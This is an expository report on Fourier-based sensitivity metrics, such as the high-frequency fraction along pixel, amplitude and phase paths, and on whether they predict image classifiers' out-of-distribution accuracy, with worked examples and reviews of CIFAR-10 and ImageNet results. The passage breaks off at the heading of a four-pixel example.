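# Fourier Sensitivity Metrics as Predictors of Out-of-Distribution Accuracy in Image Classifiers

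## Accuracy on shifted data and the two meanings of frequency

Fourier sensitivity metrics measure how much altering the waves that make up an image changes a classifier's outputs. Researchers compute them on ordinary test images to try to predict how accurate the classifier will be on images unlike those it was trained on. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) proposed several such metrics and compared them with older predictors across dozens of networks.

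An image classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. After training it on labelled images, developers measure its accuracy, which is how often its most probable label is correct on test images it has not seen. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on test images collected from the same source and by the same procedure as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on images that differ systematically from the training images. This difference is called a distribution shift, and moving a wildlife camera to another forest can cause one. Accuracy usually falls under a distribution shift, and it falls further for some classifiers than for others.

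### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and objects. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually crop the images to 224 by 224 pixels.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedures to build two new test sets. CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 new images from the same pool as CIFAR-10, and ImageNetV2 has 10,000 new photographs from Flickr. Classifier accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, instead used algorithms to corrupt existing test images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including Gaussian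 noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each, and CIFAR-10-C does the same to the CIFAR-10 test images.

The other four sets use ImageNet's labels. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons, sketches and sculptures of the classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains only sketches and line drawings. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, misclassified. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

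*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the images are unmodified and synthetic if someone has modified them to test robustness. The paper evaluates 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and finds that robustness to synthetic shifts often carries over little or not at all to natural ones. A predictor that works on ImageNet-C may therefore fail on ImageNetV2, so predictors need separate tests on synthetic and natural shifts.

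### The straight line and effective robustness

Recht and colleagues found that the models kept almost the same ranking on the new images, and that on ImageNet a simple formula gave the new accuracy as 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models and a much wider range of shifts. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy and applied the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, to both axes. The transform maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, so a step from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as a step from 50% to 84.1%. This suits accuracy because it cannot exceed 100%. The points fall much closer to a straight line on this scale than on the raw one.

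R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on another accounts for, and it runs from 0 to 1. Miller and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 for ImageNetV2, and 0.990 and 0.940 for the fog and brightness corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection of CIFAR-10, changing the network size, training time or amount of training data almost always moved a model along the fitted line.

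Their toy calculation helps explain the line. Suppose the images of two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with means μ and −μ and spread σ. The probit of a linear classifier's ID accuracy is then θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), where θ is its weight vector. Let the shift scale the mean by α, move it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and scale the spread by γ. The probit of the new accuracy is α/γ times the old one, plus an error term proportional to θ·Δ/‖θ‖. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the error shrinks like 1/√d and all the classifiers fall close to one line with slope α/γ.

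The calculation also shows how the linear trend can fail. Real images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A classifier that relies on the low-variance directions can do well on clean images, but noise of equal strength in every direction overwhelms the signal it uses. A classifier with the same ID accuracy that relies on the high-variance directions loses little accuracy under the same noise. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The R² was only 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise, but 0.93 with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images.

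A single model can also lie above or below the line. Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as its OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet images. The formula of Recht and colleagues predicts 66.7% on ImageNetV2, and the network scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness was 0.3 points, which is within measurement error. Effective robustness has tended to be small. Among accurate models, the outliers that Taori and colleagues list include a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, at 2.1 points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

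Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, instead uses the term for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and warns that the two definitions can disagree when the compared models differ in ID accuracy. In this report, the term always means the distance from the line.

### How far the line has held

Exceptions to the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy were reported from the beginning. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported cases where models with higher ID accuracy had lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy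 data combined with nuisance features can be enough to cause this reversal.

Work from 2025 has mostly found again that ID and OOD accuracy are correlated when accuracy is measured over a whole test set. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually strengthening shifts, found this correlation and attributed the better OOD accuracy of larger models to their better ID accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, also found it in most leading benchmarks, but they see it as a flaw in the benchmarks. They argue that a strong positive correlation should not appear if a shift lowers the accuracy of models that rely on accidental cues.

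A more damaging problem is that a strong correlation across a whole test set can hide a reversed one within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote an algorithm that searches a shifted test set for the images on which ID accuracy is the worst predictor of OOD accuracy. In one task, the Pearson correlation (whose square is the R² of a straight-line fit) was 0.86 across all 71,433 shifted chest X-rays but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The search optimises for this outcome, which is a reason for some scepticism, but the final test used models that had played no part in the selection, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The size of the reversed subset varies a lot. In PACS, a small set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was only 6% of the images. They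 did not search any of the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet test sets above, so we don't know how much of ImageNetV2, for example, would behave this way.

Results from 2026 add failures in related settings. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) varies the mix of data sources and finds that accuracy on the worst-served group does not follow ID performance. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) ranks 18 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, by their errors on questions about random objects and again by how often they report an absent object that the scene suggests. The rank correlation between the two was −0.15, or practically none.

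### Amplitude and phase

The noise experiment of Miller and colleagues turned on the directions in which images vary, and the Fourier transform is the usual way to sort those directions. It rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own direction and spacing. For a grey image of M by N pixels with brightness x(m, n), the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform computes one complex number per wave:

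X(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

where the sum runs over all pixels, and u and v count the cycles that the wave completes down and across the image. For a colour image the same sum applies to each colour channel. The length of the complex number is the wave's amplitude, or strength. Its angle is the phase, which fixes where the bright stripes fall. The inverse transform adds the waves up again and returns the original image exactly.

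Shifting an image sideways with wraparound changes the phases of its Fourier components but not their amplitudes. Phases hold most of what a viewer recognises, because an edge appears where many waves change from dark to light at the same place. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore expect that changing the amplitudes can leave an image's meaning intact, while a large enough change to the phases destroys it.

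### Image frequency and function frequency

Image frequency is how fast brightness varies across a picture. A clear sky changes slowly and is made up almost entirely of low-frequency waves, while gravel changes every pixel or two and needs high-frequency ones. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it is strongest relative to the image at high frequencies, where it does its damage.

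Function frequency is how fast a classifier's output varies as its input moves through the space of all possible images. If a photograph of a cat is blended step by step into a photograph of a dog, the probability of "cat" may fall smoothly from near 1 to near 0, which is a low-frequency curve, or it may rise and fall several times along the way, which is a high-frequency one. Either curve can occur whether the photographs themselves are smooth, like sky, or rough, like gravel.

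Image frequency and function frequency are easy to confuse because the Fourier transform measures both. Image frequency comes from transforming an image's pixels, and function frequency comes from transforming the classifier's outputs along a series of images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues combine the two in their metrics. They gradually change an image's Fourier amplitudes or phases, often only at its lower frequencies, and measure how unsteadily the classifier's predictions change.

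### The Fourier heat map

The Fourier heat map, an older tool described in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), deals with image frequency alone. Each cell in the map shows a classifier's error rate on test images altered by a wave of a single frequency (i, j), with the lowest frequencies in the middle. The wave is an image U whose norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) is 1. Its Fourier transform has at most two non-zero entries, at (i, j) and at the mirror-image position, because the transform of any real-valued image has this symmetry. Each test image x becomes x + r·v·U, where v is a fixed strength and r is a random sign, with the wave added separately in each colour channel. A 32 by 32 image has 514 distinct frequencies once the mirror pairs are merged, so a complete map for CIFAR-10 takes 514 passes through the test images.

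A bright cell means that a faint ripple of that spacing and direction is enough to mislead the classifier. In the 2019 maps, a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies, while networks trained with noisy images had a different pattern. The map is limited as a forecasting tool because ranking models requires choosing how to condense its several hundred numbers. Each cell also records only the effect of a single change of fixed size, and leaves out how the output varies between the original image and the changed one.

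### The practical question

People choosing between classifiers seldom have labelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used, so it would be useful to know whether a property measured on ordinary test images predicts which models will stay accurate on shifted ones. The Fourier metrics use only the ID test set, while other label-free methods need more data. For example, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates OOD accuracy from how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires running them on unlabelled images from the shifted source.

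Such a forecast may be possible. Mohammad and Younis edited 100 source images so that a cue, such as the surrounding scene or a word pasted into the picture, suggested the wrong answer, and measured how much each vision-language model's error rose compared with a control edit. For pasted words, this measure predicted which of nine models not used to design it would be misled by real handwritten stickers on real objects, with a rank correlation of 0.93. In that test, though, the edit closely resembled the later shift. A Fourier metric has to work with a much more general kind of edit, and it has to improve on ID accuracy, which requires no extra measurement. On ImageNetV2, ID accuracy explains almost all of the variation among standard models (R² = 0.996). A Fourier metric has more room to improve predictions for models that deviate from the linear trend, and for corruptions such as Gaussian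 noise on CIFAR-10, where ID accuracy explains less than half of the variation.

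## High-frequency fraction: how smoothly predictions change along a path

The high-frequency fraction (HFF) estimates a classifier's function frequency. The direct way to find a function's frequencies is to evaluate it on a dense, regular grid of inputs and take the Fourier transform of the results. This works for a function of one or two variables, but a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and a cropped ImageNet image has 150,528. A grid with only two values for each number in a CIFAR-10 image would contain 2^3072 images, a 925-digit number, and two values are far too few to show a wave.

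In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2022) sampled the classifier along straight lines between pairs of test images. Because a line has only one dimension, about a hundred evaluations are enough to cover it. *Models Out Of Line*, also led by Fridovich-Keil, tests this pixel-path measure as a predictor of OOD accuracy and computes its amplitude and phase metrics in nearly the same way.

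### Spectral bias

Researchers became interested in function frequency while trying to explain why large networks, which have enough parameters to memorise random labels, usually generalise well when the labels are real. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) offered the partial explanation that networks learn slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones, a tendency they called spectral bias.

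In their simplest experiment, they trained a network of six layers, each with 256 units, to reproduce a function of one variable made of ten sine waves, ranging from 5 to 50 cycles over the interval. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. When they nudged the trained weights in random directions, the fast waves deteriorated sooner than the slow ones, which suggests that fast variation needs many weights tuned precisely to one another.

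The theory covers ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into regions with flat boundaries and is linear inside each region. Rahaman and colleagues derived its Fourier transform from this geometry. In almost every direction of a d-dimensional input space, the strength of a component with frequency k falls off as 1/k^(d+1), although it can fall as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the boundaries. The function's steepest slope also limits the size of the components. The size of the weights limits that slope, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually, so the network learns high frequencies late. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still teach the effect through this ReLU analysis, but *How You Start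 Matters for Generalization* (2022) proved a more general version for practically any model trained by gradient methods. It also found that networks whose functions have higher frequencies before training tend to generalise poorly.

Rahaman and colleagues tested real images indirectly, because Fourier coefficients required too much computation even for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. They took two classes of digits and added a wave, sin(k‖x‖), to the training labels. Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, so the wave varies with distance from the all-zero image. Low-frequency label noise damaged performance on clean validation labels, but high-frequency noise did little harm to the best validation score, because the network fitted the true labels first and the noise later. The method is awkward for studying ordinary trained classifiers because it requires training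 a new network for every frequency and changes the training labels.

### From a path to a number

The pixel-path method needs only a trained classifier and some test images. It has six steps.

1. Choose two test images, x₀ and x₁. If they belong to the same class, the line between them is a within-class path, and otherwise it is a between-class path.
2. Normalise the pixels by the mean and standard deviation of the training images, and build a series of mixtures x_λ = (1 − λ)x₀ + λx₁, with λ rising from 0 to 1.
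3. Run the classifier on every mixture and record the probability that it assigns to each class. This gives one curve per class.
4. Take the one-dimensional discrete Fourier transform (DFT) of each curve. For class m and frequency f, the coefficient is Ŷ_f[m] = Σ ŷ_t[m] · e^(−2πift), where ŷ_t[m] is the probability of class m on the t-th image of the path and the sum runs over all the images.
5. Average the magnitudes of the coefficients over the classes at each frequency. Call the result A(f).
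6. Divide the sum of A(f) over the frequencies above a cutoff by the sum of A(f) over all frequencies. The quotient is the HFF of the path.

The frequency f is measured in cycles per image along the path. The highest frequency a series can represent is 0.5 cycles per image, a wave that goes up and down on alternate images. *Spectral Bias in Practice* sets the cutoff at 0.05, and *Models Out Of Line* sets it at 10% of the maximum frequency, which is also 0.05. A wave therefore counts as high-frequency if it completes a cycle in fewer than 20 images.

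A single path provides little information, so the researchers averaged over many. On CIFAR-10 they drew 200 random pairs from each of the ten classes and 200 from each of the 45 pairs of different classes, for a total of 2,000 within-class and 9,000 between-class paths. On ImageNet they drew 50 pairs from each of the 1,000 classes, but only 1,000 between-class paths, with each class supplying an endpoint for exactly two of them. Each HFF value in the study required hundreds of thousands of classifier evaluations, but no retraining.

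### A worked example

This example uses a path of 100 images and a classifier with two classes, whose probabilities always add up to 1. The scores below come from applying the steps above directly. The calculation uses frequencies from 0 to 0.5 and includes the constant term (the coefficient at f = 0, which reflects the curve's average level). It applies no window, so it does not fade out the ends of the series before the transform.

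| Probability of the first class along the path | HFF |
| --- | --- |
| Stays the same throughout | 0 |
| Falls evenly from 1 to 0, then rises evenly back to 1 | 0.02 |
| Switches from 0.55 to 0.45 halfway | 0.06 |
| Switches from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway | 0.20 |
| Switches from 1 to 0 halfway | 0.27 |
| Falls evenly from 1 to 0 | 0.31 |
| Flips between 1 and 0 every five images | 0.52 |

The rapid flipping gets the highest score, as it should. Surprisingly, an even slide from one class to the other scores higher than an abrupt switch, although the even slide is about as smooth as a complete change of prediction can be. It also scores about fifteen times as high as a slide there and back, where the probability changes twice as fast.

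This happens because the DFT represents a series by waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over its length, which has the same effect as joining the path into a loop, with the first image following the last. On the even slide, the probability falls gently from 1 to 0 and then jumps back to 1 at the join. A jump requires waves of every frequency, including those above the cutoff. The path that slides there and back ends where it began, so it has no jump at the join. The abrupt switch has two jumps, one in the middle and one at the join, but because they are exactly half a path apart, their contributions cancel at every even-numbered frequency. The magnitude above the cutoff is therefore about the same as for the slide (37 against 40), while the magnitude below it is greater (99 against 87), so the quotient is smaller.

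Running each curve forwards and then backwards before the transform would remove the mismatch. The abrupt switch would still score about 0.27, but the even slide would drop to about 0.01, which matches what most people mean by smooth.

The three switches in the table have the same shape and differ only in size, yet their scores run from 0.06 to 0.27. This is because the constant term always adds up to 100 over the classes on a path of 100 images, however the probabilities move, while the other coefficients grow with the size of the change. HFF therefore largely measures how much the prediction changed between the start and end of the path, and only partly how jerkily it changed. A useless classifier that gives every image the same probabilities would get the best possible score, 0. A network that moves from 0.75 to 0.25 picks the same labels as one that moves from 1 to 0 but scores as smoother.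 Developers can make a network less confident without changing its answers by dividing its raw scores by a constant greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities, and this would lower the HFF on a path like this one.

The scores also depend on calculation conventions. If the constant term is left out, a halfway switch of any size scores 0.43, and an unchanging prediction has no score because the quotient is zero divided by zero. Counting the negative frequencies, which mirror the positive ones, raises the full switch's score from 0.27 to 0.34. One of the full switch's waves is exactly at the 0.05 cutoff, and counting that wave as high-frequency gives 0.32. *Models Out Of Line* reports that HFF on its amplitude and phase paths usually lies between 0.1 and 0.3, which is consistent with including the constant term. Its code was released with a set of CIFAR-10 networks under the name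 RobustNets, and any comparison of new HFF values with the published ones should use that code's conventions.

### Equal distances and equal steps

The two papers space the images on a path differently. *Spectral Bias in Practice* keeps the distance between neighbouring images constant, at 1 for CIFAR-10 and 7 for ImageNet, measured as the norm of the difference between the normalised images. Paths between less similar images therefore contain more steps, and most paths have 50 to 100 images. *Models Out Of Line* uses 100 evenly spaced values of λ for every path.

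Frequency measures variation per unit of distance in pixel space if the images are a fixed distance apart, but variation per path if every path has the same number of images. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier's output oscillates once every 15 units of distance. With images one unit apart, that is 0.067 cycles per image on any path, so it always counts as high-frequency. With 100 images per path, the same oscillation has 0.067 cycles per image on a path of length 100, which counts as high-frequency, and 0.033 on a path of length 50, which counts as low-frequency.

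Equal distances also have a drawback, because the score depends on the number of images. The full halfway switch scores 0.27 on a path of 100 images but 0.35 on a path of 50. If images from the same class tend to lie closer together than images from different classes, some of the difference between within-class and between-class HFF will come from path length. Comparisons between classifiers are safer if every classifier runs on the same pairs of images. HFF values from the two papers are not interchangeable, even for the same network.

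### Checking the measure against known frequencies

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the pixel-path measure on functions whose frequency they set themselves. Each function blended an image's correct label with an even distribution over all ten classes. The weight of the blend followed a radial wave, sin(2πf(‖x‖ − c)), where c is the average norm of the training images. These functions need no training, so their frequency f is known exactly. As f was raised from 0 to 0.05, the curves along within-class paths became visibly less smooth and the HFF rose.

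The check confirms that the measure moves in the right direction, but it is a weaker test than it appears. Neighbouring images on a CIFAR-10 path are one unit apart, so the norm can change by at most one unit between them. If f is expressed in the same units, as the description implies, the wave completes at most 0.05 cycles per image and does not exceed the cutoff. The extra HFF would have to come from magnitude that leaks past the cutoff, for example because the two ends of a path do not match. In that case, the test did not include the rapid changes the cutoff is meant to catch.

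The researchers also trained networks from scratch on the same blended labels, then compared each network's loss on clean validation labels with its loss on validation labels blended in the same way. When a network begins to learn the wave, its loss on the blended labels falls while its loss on the clean ones stalls or rises. All six CIFAR-10 architectures learned slow waves more readily than fast ones. This extends the findings of Rahaman and colleagues, who used two classes of digits, to modern networks and ten classes.

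They then replaced the radial wave with one that varies in a single direction of image space, sin(2πf⟨x, v⟩), where v is a picture of stripes with one image frequency. They kept the function frequency f at 0.038 and varied the image frequency of the stripes. All six architectures learned the wave most readily when the stripes had a low, but not zero, image frequency. Natural images vary most in those directions, so the networks seem to be most responsive where their training data varied most. This is one reason to expect a link between a classifier's sensitivity and the frequency content of its training images.

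Training on blended labels also let the researchers compare their two methods. Counterintuitively, networks trained on faster waves had a lower HFF along pixel paths than networks trained on slower ones, because they fit the fast waves poorly and the functions they learned contained less of the wave. Two Wide-ResNets (a wider variant of ResNet) and the smallest of the other networks did not fit a wave of frequency 0.04 at all.

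### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The six CIFAR-10 architectures were two Wide-ResNets, three sizes of a Shake-Shake network, and a PyramidNet. Shake-Shake regularisation randomly reweights parallel branches during training, and the PyramidNet used a stronger version of it. Without data augmentation, test accuracies ranged from 89.4% for the smaller Wide-ResNet to 95.8% for the PyramidNet. The ten ImageNet models were pretrained. Three were ResNets, five were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and two were CoAtNets, which combine both designs. Their accuracies ranged from 64.3% to 81.7%.

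Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that more accurate models have lower HFF on within-class paths and higher HFF on between-class paths. They interpret this as the model learning to group the images by class, with little variation inside a group and sharp changes between groups. During training, function frequency rose along between-class paths and fell along within-class paths on all six CIFAR-10 networks, although they had expected it simply to rise because of spectral bias.

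The pattern held for several other ways of improving accuracy. In each experiment, the researchers changed one part of the training and remeasured all six CIFAR-10 architectures.

- More training examples lowered the within-class HFF and slightly raised the between-class HFF.
- More effective data augmentation, which alters training images at random, lowered the within-class HFF.
- Self-distillation, where a network learns from the predictions of an earlier network of the same design, produced a student that was smoother within classes and more accurate than its teacher.
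- A moderate amount of Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered the within-class HFF, but too much of it raised the HFF again.

The Mixup result, unlike the others, needs caution. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, and a pixel path consists entirely of such blends, so the metric is computed on the kind of input the network was trained on.

Small differences in HFF deserve some scepticism, because some of them changed direction between a draft of the paper and the published version. In the draft, two automatic augmentation methods, RandAugment and AutoAugment, made a Wide-ResNet slightly less smooth within classes, but the published appendix reports that better augmentation made all six networks smoother there. The draft also reported that more training data lowered the HFF both within and between classes, while the published version reports a slight rise between classes.

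Smoother predictions are not always more accurate, either. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, slowed the learning of fast label noise in all six networks. In the draft's measurements on a Shake-Shake network, stronger weight decay lowered the HFF on both kinds of path, but accuracy was highest at intermediate strengths, 0.0005 and 0.001. A very low HFF may therefore mean that the penalty has kept the network from learning variation it needed.

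Results on ImageNet were less uniform. A standard ResNet-50 became less smooth between classes during training, while its within-class HFF stayed level or fell slightly. Across the ten models, overall HFF changed in different ways during training, but the gap between between-class and within-class HFF grew in all of them. Function frequency rose sharply in the two CoAtNets but not in the other eight models. Comparing HFF across architecture families is therefore riskier than comparing it within one.

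The data also affects the score. A ResNet-50 had a higher HFF along paths inside a visually varied ImageNet class than along paths inside a uniform one. The same held for most of the ten models, though again not for the CoAtNets. An average within-class HFF therefore depends on how many varied classes the test set contains, so two HFF values are comparable only if they come from the same test set.

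### How much of this is accuracy under another name

The correlation between HFF and accuracy is partly built into the measure. The researchers note that a model must change its prediction somewhere on a path between images of different classes, and HFF mostly records such a change, as the worked example shows. An accurate model gives the same answer at both ends of a within-class path and different answers at the ends of a between-class path, so its HFF will be low on the first and high on the second, almost regardless of its predictions in between.

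A rough calculation suggests how much accuracy alone could affect HFF. Suppose that a ten-class network is always fully confident, changes its answer at most once on a path, at the halfway point, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes. A path then has an HFF of 0 if the answers at its two ends agree and 0.27 if they differ. At 89.4% accuracy, the ends of a within-class path would get different answers about 20% of the time, for an average HFF of about 0.05. At 95.8%, they would differ about 8% of the time, for an average of about 0.02. The between-class average would rise only from 0.269 to 0.272. The within-class average would therefore fall by more than half, although the two hypothetical networks differ only in accuracy.

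Real networks are less tidy than the calculation assumes, and accurate ones may also be smoother in a deeper sense. But the calculation means that a correlation between within-class HFF and accuracy on new images of the same kind is weak evidence for the smoothness explanation. The same overlap makes it hard for pixel HFF to add much to ID accuracy when predicting OOD accuracy.

### Limitations of pixel paths

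Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe the measure as coarse. It examines the classifier only along selected lines, averages over many paths and all the classes, and sorts every frequency into one of two bins. They report that the exact position of the cutoff does not affect their qualitative results, and that finer resolution is possible with more computation. Because of the averaging, the same mean HFF can come from a network whose predictions fluctuate a little on every path or from one that is steady on most paths and erratic on a few. These two networks might behave quite differently on shifted images.

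Their other stated limitation is that most points on a pixel path are mixtures of two photographs, which look like double exposures. Researchers commonly picture natural images as lying on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and a straight line between two points on a curved surface leaves it. Pixel HFF therefore measures the classifier mainly on images unlike any it will see in training or afterwards. A mixture also has no obviously correct label, so it is unclear where along a between-class path a good classifier's prediction should change. The amplitude paths of *Models Out Of Line* avoid this second problem because they start from one image and usually leave its subject recognisable to the end.

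## Amplitude and phase paths between two images

Amplitude paths and phase paths, like pixel paths, move gradually from one ordinary test image towards another. An amplitude path changes the first image's amplitudes and keeps its phases, while a phase path changes the phases and keeps the amplitudes. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues designed both for *Models Out Of Line* on the premise, drawn from research on signals and human vision, that an image's phases hold most of its meaning. That research also shows that people tolerate considerable phase damage, so phase paths are harder to interpret than amplitude paths.

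### Phase and human recognition

Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) rebuilt a picture from its phases alone, and the result looked like the original with exaggerated fine detail and added noise. When they used only the amplitudes, they got a small bright patch on a dark background.

In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) swapped the amplitudes and phases of two photographs, and each hybrid looked like the photograph that had supplied the phases. A recorded sentence also stayed intelligible when they kept its phases and gave every wave the same amplitude, but not when they kept its amplitudes and set the phases to zero. They attributed this to phase reflecting the location of things such as lines and points, though they did not consider any of the available justifications general or conclusive. Visualisation methods still rely on the finding. One method in *Sparks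 of Explainability* (2025) draws pictures of what a network responds to by adjusting only the phases, with the amplitudes fixed at the average for natural images.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) gives a more exact account for images whose statistics are the same at every position, such as patches of cloth. In these images, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only the phases carry relations among larger groups of pixels, such as those that form edges.

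People can still classify images after losing some of this phase information. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, showed subjects two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds and asked which one contained an animal. The researchers had shifted the phase of every wave by a random angle between −δ and +δ and left the amplitudes unchanged. Subjects were right almost every time up to δ = 90°, and more than 75% of the time at 120°. At 180°, where the phases are completely random, they did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

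Phase noise also weakens the contrast at edges, so the researchers ran a second experiment that lowered the contrast of the photographs by an equivalent amount. Subjects found those photographs easier, so phase noise does harm beyond reducing contrast. *The relation of phase noise and luminance contrast to overt attention*, a study of eye movements, found that people's judgement of whether a picture showed a natural outdoor scene depended on higher-order statistics in a highly nonlinear way, which fits with people tolerating phase damage up to a point.

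Amplitudes also carry information about a scene. Wichmann and colleagues cite work in which simple algorithms separated natural from man-made scenes with 80% accuracy using only the amplitude spectrum. But people seem to make little use of it. In a related experiment, subjects reached 75% correct after viewing the original photographs for 20 to 30 milliseconds, and they needed no more time when all the photographs had the same power spectrum. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, describe the evidence on amplitudes as mixed. In one experiment, briefly showing people a picture with the right amplitudes but random phases sped up their categorisation of a scene by 15 to 18 milliseconds, as much as briefly showing the intact picture did. Yet randomising the phases of the scene itself disrupts categorisation.

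Image classifiers often rely on amplitude more than people do. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the phases of a revolver image with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image. A convolutional network labelled the hybrid a jigsaw puzzle, but people see a revolver. The researchers argue that a robust network should be insensitive to amplitude and rely on phase, and they train networks on such hybrids.

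In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) measured how often networks classify a hybrid of one image's phases and another's amplitudes as the image that supplied the phases. Two networks with about 78% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet did so for only about 14% of pixel-level hybrids. When Yıldırım made a similar swap inside the networks' hidden layers, the predictions followed the phases about 75% of the time. The networks therefore use a kind of phase internally, but swapping phases at the input usually disrupts their predictions.

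This may be partly because networks learn to use amplitudes before phases. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on ordinary patches and on patches with their phases swapped between the classes. At first it did equally well on both, so it was using only the amplitudes. It later did worse on the swapped patches, when it began to use the phases.

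### Building a path

The construction differs from that of a pixel path only in what it mixes.

1. Choose two images, x₀ and x₁, at random from the test set. Crop them to the standard size if they come from ImageNet, and normalise the pixels as for a pixel path.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each image and split it into amplitudes (a₀ and a₁) and phases (p₀ and p₁).
3. Choose a mixing value λ between 0 and 1. For an amplitude path, replace the lower-frequency amplitudes of x₀ with (1 − λ)a₀ + λa₁ and keep all of its phases. For a phase path, replace the lower-frequency phases with (1 − λ)p₀ + λp₁ and keep all of its amplitudes.
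4. Apply the inverse transform to get an image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 evenly spaced values of λ.
6. Run the classifier on all 100 images. Compute the high-frequency fraction (HFF) of its predictions as on a pixel path, along with a new score called consistent distance, and average both over many paths.

| Dataset | Frequencies mixed on amplitude paths | Frequencies mixed on phase paths | Random paths |
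| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest 40% | Lowest 40% | 5,000 |
| ImageNet | All | Lowest 20% | 7,000 |

The percentages are fractions of the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. A square mask centred on the lowest frequencies selects the waves to mix. A CIFAR-10 image can hold waves of up to 16 cycles in each direction, so a 40% mask reaches 6 cycles and covers 169 of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients, or about 17%. The 20% mask on ImageNet likewise covers about 4% of the coefficients. These few waves still carry much of the energy in a natural photograph.

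In the first version of the paper, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues explain that they chose the cutoffs by looking at example images, to ensure that amplitude paths preserved meaning and phase paths destroyed it. The cutoffs therefore reflect their own judgement of what is recognisable, and differ between the two datasets.

An ImageNet amplitude path ends at a hybrid like those Oppenheim and Lim made, with all the phases of one photograph and all the amplitudes of another. On a CIFAR-10 amplitude path, the fine detail keeps its original amplitudes, so scores from the two datasets are not comparable. A classifier's amplitude and phase scores on ImageNet are not comparable either, because the amplitude path alters every wave and the phase path alters about 4% of them. If Yıldırım's 14% is typical of standard networks, the predicted label will have changed by the end of most of their ImageNet amplitude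 paths, even though a person would still recognise the original subject.

The researchers sort image pairs by class for pixel paths but not for amplitude and phase paths. Among the unsorted pairs, about one in ten shares a class on CIFAR-10 and about one in a thousand on ImageNet.

### A four-pixel example

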